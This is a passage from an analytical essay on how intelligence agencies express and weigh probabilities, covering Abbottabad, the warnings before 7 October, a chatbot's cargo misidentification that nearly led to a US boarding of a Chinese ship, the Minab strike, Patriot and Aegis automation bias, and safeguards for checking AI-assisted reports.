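Arithmetic may explain part of the result. A reader given numbers can calculate that the chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. A reader told only "likely" and "very likely" can't do this calculation and may conclude that the mission will probably succeed. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. If dislike was the cause, using numbers could also discourage an action that the evidence supports.

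The people who produced the estimates were less accurate, on average, when they used numbers instead of words. In the second experiment, participants judged statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. The officials' Brier scores were 14 percent worse with percentages. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 percent. Participants who used percentages more often gave estimates near 0 or 100. The gap was largest among the least accurate participants, while the more accurate half did about equally well with either method.

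An agency could therefore let analysts judge probability in whatever form they handle best, train those who exaggerate, and still give the official a number. A statistical model already produces a number, and turning it into a word for the final report discards information the official could have used.

### How accurate human estimates are

An official choosing between a model's probability and an analyst's needs to know how good analysts' forecasts usually are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports by Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the country's leaders. The forecasts had very good calibration and very good discrimination, meaning they separated events that happened from those that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and forecasts were better on easier questions.

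These were real forecasts from daily work, so they are a better standard for human performance than most laboratory results. In one example from Policy Options, forecasters judged it "very unlikely", or one chance in ten, that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. For most pairs of countries that is an easy question, and a forecaster who always answered "very unlikely" would seldom be badly wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), who had found weaker performance elsewhere, worry in *Judging political judgment* about "apple-orange comparisons" for this reason. A model that scores better than the Canadians on different questions may have had easier ones.

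The Canadian forecasts also erred towards too little certainty, which in warning work can exaggerate a danger. If analysts put the chance of war at 10 percent in cases where it breaks out only 2 percent of the time, they are underconfident that peace will last, and the reader sees five times the true risk. A ministry that takes precautions when the risk passes 5 percent would then take ones that the true risk didn't justify.

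Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite error in a much larger sample. He analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who answered surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. On the whole, the officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but about two thirds of them were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

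The wording of a question also affected their answers. Half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent. A minister who asks only "Will they attack?" may therefore get a higher estimate of the chance of an attack than one who also asks "Will they hold back?", even from an analyst who isn't trying to please.

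The surveys measured quick intuitions, which may explain why the Canadians, who worked on considered reports, did so much better. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may check its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it. Leaders, however, often rely on their own intuition when they read a report that others have carefully reviewed. Overconfidence could be at least partly corrected. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes had a better average Brier score (0.274) than those who didn't (0.291), though one survey can't show how long the improvement lasts.

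Few agencies could say which of the two patterns their analysts follow. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't routinely track the accuracy of their forecasts. Without a record of accuracy, an official has no sound basis for comparing an analyst's estimate of 30 percent with a machine's.

### One number or several for Abbottabad

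In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. According to the account Friedman and Zeckhauser follow, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that he was there as high as 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director for intelligence said 60. Most others said about 80, and some said 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were 50-50.

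Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he needed only one figure to choose between actions. Suppose a leader considers estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally credible. Using the earlier notation, where acting costs C and gains L if the estimate proves right, the average result of acting is

½ (0.4L − C) + ½ (0.8L − C) = 0.6L − C

A single estimate of 60 percent gives the same result. The range adds nothing to the choice, and a leader who receives only the range has to combine the figures alone and may do it badly. If one of ten advisers said 95 percent, six said 80, and one each said 60, 40 and 30, their average would be about 70 percent, well above Obama's 50-50. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to give more cautious estimates when the odds are unclear, which could explain such a gap.

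*The Point Of Probabilities* argues that by "50-50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that he was estimating the odds, and that the advisers' percentages hid this. Obama later said that the advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". But WUSF (2014) reports that he also described it on television as "a 55-45 situation", which sounds more like odds, though it could have been a figure of speech.

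The better objection to a single figure is that it hides why people disagree. Suppose a raid gains one point if bin Laden is there and loses one if he isn't. If every adviser says 60 percent and no more information is available, acting gains 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.4), so the leader should act. Now suppose half the advisers say 20 percent and half say 100, because they disagree about whether a photograph is genuine, and an expert can settle that tomorrow. The average is still 60 percent, but waiting is now much better. The leader can go ahead and gain a point if the photograph is genuine, or call off the raid and lose nothing if it isn't. If each outcome is equally likely, waiting is worth 0.5 points, minus any harm from the delay, compared with 0.2 for acting now.

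Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal can handle this case, since they want leaders to receive both a single probability and an assessment of how much it might change. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. One combined figure is the right input for a choice that can't wait, but the leader also needs to know what the advisers disagree about and whether anyone can resolve it. Some of the evidence on Abbottabad fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse equally well. Obama would probably have learned more from hearing how much weight each adviser gave to those explanations than from another percentage.

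Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove the most confident adviser right. Events with a 40 percent probability happen two times in five, so one raid can't show whose estimates were better calibrated.

### The same number from a machine

The experiments on machine advice described earlier can't establish whether Obama would have treated 60 percent differently if a model had produced it. Their results were mixed, and their participants were revising their own answers, whereas a minister is usually deciding how to act on someone else's.

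Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser put officials in the minister's position, but the intelligence figures in the rescue scenario came from human analysts. The officials also read that the analysts considered their judgments subjective and their information incomplete. A forecast of "3.17 percent" on a screen may come with no such warning, so the finding that numbers don't rush officials into action might not apply to it. Researchers could test this by repeating the rescue scenario and changing only the source of the figures.

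The official can reasonably give the two sources different weights if one is more accurate, but should also find out whether their figures are independent. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 10 percent, sees the model's 30 percent and moves to 20. The official then averages the model's 30 and the analyst's 20 to get 25. Because the analyst's 20 already included the model's forecast, the official has unknowingly given the model three quarters of the weight. Weighting the two original estimates equally would have given 20.

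An ensemble's average can hide disagreement between its models, just as a committee's joint estimate can hide disagreement between its members. If one model gives a 2 percent chance of war and another gives 30 percent, the published average is 16 percent, which is far from both. An official who sees the separate figures can ask why the second model's estimate is so much higher.

The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts ask a chatbot how likely an event is and compare the answer with their own. Its contributor used his own scale to ask ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, and got "Possible (30–50%)". That range overlaps both "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" in Directive 203, and Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Comparing estimates could start a useful argument if the analyst writes one down before asking the chatbot.

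### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Clear wording and good evidence can still fail to persuade a reader who is sure of the opposite. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack from Gaza more than a year before Hamas carried out a very similar attack on 7 October. The plan, about 40 pages long, described a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

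Many Israeli leaders believed at the time that Hamas did not want a major war and lacked the ability to carry out such a plan. An official who firmly believes this can weigh strong evidence correctly and still think an attack very unlikely. Suppose that preparing for the attack would have made the exercise 20 times as likely. An official who had put the chance of an attack at 5 percent should then raise it to about 51 percent. One who had put it at 0.1 percent should raise it only to about 2 percent, which is still "almost no chance" in the directive's terms.

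The second official may also explain the evidence away. If he thinks Hamas stages such exercises to impress its supporters, he will consider the exercise about equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, and it will hardly change his estimate. Putting a percentage on the warning wouldn't fix that, because he disputes what the exercise means.

It might help if analysts agreed on what evidence would mean before it arrived. Under Directive 203, American analysts are supposed to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgments if detected. An Israeli assessment that the plan was beyond Hamas's ability could have listed a full rehearsal as one of those indicators. The colonel could still have rejected the July warning, but he would have had to explain why a sign his own side had chosen in advance no longer counted.

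## How a wrong assessment reaches commanders and what can stop it

Unlike the Israeli colonel, who dismissed a warning that proved right, American commanders prepared in spring 2026 to act on a false one after a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials caught the error.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During that spring's war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list,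 and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

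All of this depends on people CNN did not name, four of whom described the move to intercept. Ynetnews also credits all four with the detail that armed personnel were preparing to board, but Hindustan Times credits only two. Many outlets have retold the story without adding independent evidence, so a reader who has seen it in ten places has still seen one report, like the analyst who found five copies of an informant's claim. The four sources may not be independent either, since they could have heard about the episode at the same briefing. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

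CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. TechRadar's *‘It almost started a war’* adds that outsiders do not know which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had made a mistake. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

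The retellings also differ on who gathered the material. In Ynetnews's version, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed both into it. If the chatbot chose the documents, a one-sided search could have caused the error, and the agency should examine the search program. If the analyst chose them, the chatbot misread material that the analyst already had and could have checked.

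Ynetnews does not say why the officials took a second look. If a procedure required it, the military has a safeguard, though it worked late. But the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because somebody happened to be suspicious. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number.

### Why the report looked reliable

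The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Their mistake was understandable, because the official format used to be a sign of the work behind a report. Writing up a claim in that format took effort, and an analyst who made the effort would often notice that the evidence was weak.

Suppose analysts used to write up nine in ten true claims but only one in ten false ones. A claim with an even chance of being true would then have a 90 percent chance once it appeared in a finished report. If a chatbot can write up anything in seconds, analysts might send out nine in ten false claims too. The reports would look the same, but the fact that a claim had been written up would no longer be evidence for it, and its chance of being true would stay at 50 percent.

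The analyst seems to have made an error of commission, but the commanders made a different mistake. They apparently didn't know that a machine had produced the claim, so that can't be why they trusted it. They trusted it because it was in an intelligence report, and they rely on such reports every day. A course on automation bias would not have helped them unless the report had shown that the claim came from a machine.

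Too much trust in a report can also make skipping a check seem reasonable. Suppose boarding a ship that carries nuclear components gains 10 points and boarding an innocent Chinese ship loses 20 points. A check takes six hours and always finds the truth, but one guilty ship in ten gets away in the meantime. The table gives the average result of each choice.

| Chance that the report is right | Board at once | Check first |
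|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 6.3 |

Checking is better whenever the report has less than about a 95 percent chance of being right. A commander who believes that standard reports are right 98 percent of the time should therefore board at once. If such reports are in fact right 70 percent of the time, boarding at once loses more than five points on average, even though the commander reasoned correctly from what he believed.

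Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under more pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. These are impressions, and research on the effect of experience is mixed. The claim about pressure is more plausible. An office that goes from ten reports a day to thirty has a third of the time to check each one, unless it hires more people or uses the hours saved on drafting for checking.

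### An outdated record in Minab

An outdated record can do as much harm as an invented one. On the first day of the war with Iran, US air strikes on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The US had earlier classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility.

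The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces part of the error to 2019. That year an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

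AI's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that the military's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. In March 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. By October, according to The Straits Times, a Bloomberg investigation had found that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery among the causes. These accounts may be compatible, because a person who accepts a machine's output without checking it has made a human error.

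None of these accounts shows that an AI system nominated the school as a target. "Over-reliance" could mean that, but it could also mean that people drew up the list and trusted software to rank it, or assumed the software would catch outdated entries. The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

Military Times reports that whether a human had verified the target became central to the inquiries. Human verification alone would not show that the target was correct. The error was in the target database, so anyone who checked the coordinates against it would have found a match. Checking a different source, such as recent satellite images or the 2019 note, could have saved the school.

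If checking one target against new images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. A military can do much of this checking before a war begins, but only with enough trained staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

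Software could take over part of this work. Some targeting experts hope it will compare the target list with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Reviewers would then use it to find reasons not to strike. It would still miss a school that no map showed, and a reviewer who came to depend on its flags might stop checking the targets it had not flagged.

### Patriot, Aegis and what each service taught

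Whether people check a machine depends partly on what their organisation has taught them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide their own missiles to shoot them down. They also offer similar levels of automation. Operators can identify each radar track themselves, let the system pick out threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

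The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves the crew very little time. Critics complained that Patriot training drilled crews in set responses and gave them little practice in judgment. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, so requiring human confirmation did not prevent the error. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, software and operating rules, so training and doctrine were only part of the cause.

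The Navy tended to rely on its sailors more than on automation. Several sailors work on identifying each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be malfunctioning, but it also instructs crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not given the correct reply.

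In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

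Kahn and colleagues write only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", so the error may not have been algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion would mean that a sailor read "climbing" and decided the computer was wrong. But a sailor who expected an attack could also have misread "climbing" as "descending" and thought the computer agreed with him. More trust in Aegis might have helped in the first case, but the second called for a clearer display or a colleague reading the same screen aloud.

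The warning of an assault may have contributed to the crew's mistake. If it made them expect an attacker, they would have needed less evidence to believe they saw one. A warning office that alerts armed forces should remember that the alert changes how people interpret what they see next.

The comparison shows that two services can use similar machines in very different ways. It doesn't show which way is safer, because Kahn and colleagues chose well-known accidents and don't report how many correct decisions were made under each approach. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

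### Safeguards at the analyst's desk

An agency could require analysts to record their own judgment before they consult an AI system. In the ship case, the analyst would have had to write down what the manifest alone showed, and a reviewer could then have seen that the nuclear components first appeared in the chatbot's answer.

There is little evidence that answering before seeing the machine's output reduces errors. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice, so those experiments can't show what people would have done otherwise. They followed wrong advice much less often than people in the Wharton experiments, who could open the chatbot straight away, but the tasks and advice were too different for a fair comparison. Writing down a first answer might also make people defend it against good advice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning analysts to answer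 before or after they see the machine's output, with right and wrong advice in both groups.

The evidence on explanations is mixed, and the two large reviews of people working with AI reached different conclusions about them. The Wharton chatbot explained both its right and wrong answers, but no group received answers without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations made matters worse.

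Whether the analyst can check an explanation probably matters. A chatbot might justify its conclusion about the ship by citing line 14 of the manifest, a part number and the catalogue that lists it. The analyst could look up the part in a few minutes. If the chatbot instead wrote that the cargo was "consistent with a weapons programme", the analyst would have a reason to believe the conclusion but no specific evidence to check.

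Showing participants the forecast's probabilities helped them in the road-salting experiment, where the forecast deserved some trust. In Tao's simulated crisis, the indicators gave little support for the AI's high estimate, but some participants followed it anyway. A chatbot's probability estimate can mislead people in the same way unless someone has tested such estimates against how often the predicted events happen.

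Doubt can also disappear when an assessment is rewritten. Suppose a chatbot writes that a ship "may be carrying" centrifuge parts, and the analyst asks it to put the answer into the official format. If the chatbot changes the phrase to "is carrying", commanders will never see the doubt. Nobody has reported that this happened in the ship case. An office could guard against it with little effort by having the analyst compare every expression of likelihood before and after the rewrite.

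People recommend training more often than any other safeguard. Kahn and colleagues want organisations to set standards for what users must understand about a system, and to update their policies when the technology changes. One of their reasons is how Tesla handled its driver-assistance software. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars because drivers were misusing a feature, and sent out an update with more alerts. The update came with an optional written summary but no training. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. An agency that announces a new version of its chatbot by email, without training, would be making the same mistake.

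The half-hour session in the SAGE trial is some evidence that training helps, and the West Point result is weaker evidence. But the Patriot crews were also trained, and their drills seem to have taught them to agree with the machine quickly.

Good training would mix cases in which the machine is right with cases in which it is wrong. Otherwise, analysts can pass by rejecting everything when the machine is always wrong, or by accepting everything when it is always right, and nobody will notice that they accept everything until the machine makes an error in real use.

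Skills also fade when people rarely use them. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane, something its automatic systems normally prevent, while facing more alerts than they could make sense of. Some analysts of the crash feared that automation had left pilots with too little practice. An intelligence analyst who has let a chatbot read every manifest for three years could likewise be too out of practice to judge whether one of its readings is wrong. An office could have analysts do some of the work unaided to maintain their skills, and compare those results from year to year to measure any decline.

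### Safeguards after the report leaves the desk

A label could tell commanders that AI helped produce a report. The officials in the ship case learned this only when they looked closely, and a label might have led them to look sooner. But a label could also make commanders trust the report too much, because the weight-guessing experiment suggests that people may rely more on advice when they know it came from an algorithm.

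A general "AI-assisted" label will also lose its value as more people use AI. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months. Suppose 5 percent of reports are wrong, and the label appears on 95 percent of the wrong ones and 80 percent of the right ones. The label should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error only from 5 to about 6 percent, so most readers will sensibly ignore it.

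They would learn more from a narrower label. Suppose the writer must mark any main conclusion that a chatbot inferred and no person has confirmed, and that this mark appears on 40 percent of wrong reports but only 2 percent of right ones. A marked report would then have about a 51 percent chance of being wrong. On the ship report, the mark would have appeared beside the identification of the cargo, the one claim that mattered. This works only if analysts apply the mark honestly, which they have a reason not to do when they are in a hurry.

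Independent verification was the safeguard that worked in the ship case. According to The Indian Express, more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and caught the mistake. However, a second reader doesn't always help, as the two-person crews in the flight simulator and the repeated reviews in Minab showed. A reviewer who reads only the finished report can check whether it is clear and well argued. To find out whether the cargo is what the report claims, the reviewer has to start from the manifest, preferably without having seen the conclusion or asked the same chatbot.

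No agency can independently check every report. If an office sends out 1,000 reports a week and each check takes two hours, it needs 50 people who do nothing else. If ten of those reports lead a commander to plan an operation, checking only those takes 20 hours. The check should begin when the planning begins. In the ship case, the check seems to have begun when the planning was nearly over, which left little time for delays or for a question that took a day to answer.

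People who reject a machine's advice also need time to find a better answer. In the Wharton experiments, those who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure rarely found the right one. An analyst with two minutes to assess a claim about a ship's cargo may doubt it but have no alternative to offer. His commander then has to choose between a definite claim and a vague doubt, and is more likely to accept the claim.

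People who doubt an assessment can have a better chance of stopping it when the default is not to act. Patriot's automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, while its semi-automatic mode waits for someone to confirm the target. The operation against the Chinese ship resembled the automatic mode, since it went forward until officials intervened. Commanders could instead require a named person to confirm the cargo from the original intelligence before anyone boards, and let the operation lapse without that confirmation. However, some ships carrying real weapons components would escape while people checked.

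Even this rule can become a formality, and Patriot operators confirmed wrong targets in 2003. A confirmation is worth more if the person giving it has to write down the evidence, such as the line in the manifest and who translated it.

Commanders can make waiting less risky by taking easily reversed steps while the check goes on. They can launch aircraft and recall them if the assessment proves wrong, but if armed sailors have already boarded a Chinese ship, an apology may not resolve the dispute.

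### The rules in force

Recent US policy has pushed harder for wider use of AI than for checking its output. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a memo that calls for the department to put leading American models "directly in the hands" of its three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the memo directs the department to become "AI-first". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points out that the Pentagon has advertised GenAI.mil for formatting documents, among other uses. However, nobody has established that the analyst in the ship case used that platform.

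The same policy may not cause the same mistake everywhere, because parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before it is used in an operation. This leaves offices free to experiment and to fit their checks to their work. But a commander receives reports from many offices and cannot tell from a standard format which of them checked the chatbot's answer.

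Directive 203 partly fills the gap for intelligence analysts. It requires them to describe the quality of data and methods, and on a plain reading that should cover a conclusion that came from a chatbot. There is no public information on whether the ship report met this requirement or whether anyone checked.

The Decoder reports that under US doctrine commanders decide what to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. A further step, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war with Iran, but it remains unclear whether anyone began the vetting. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is no real guidance on how keeping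 a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose more about Minab. According to The Straits Times, a provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon decided that it had finished. Officials have described the investigation as all but complete for several months, but in October the Pentagon was still saying publicly that it was under way.
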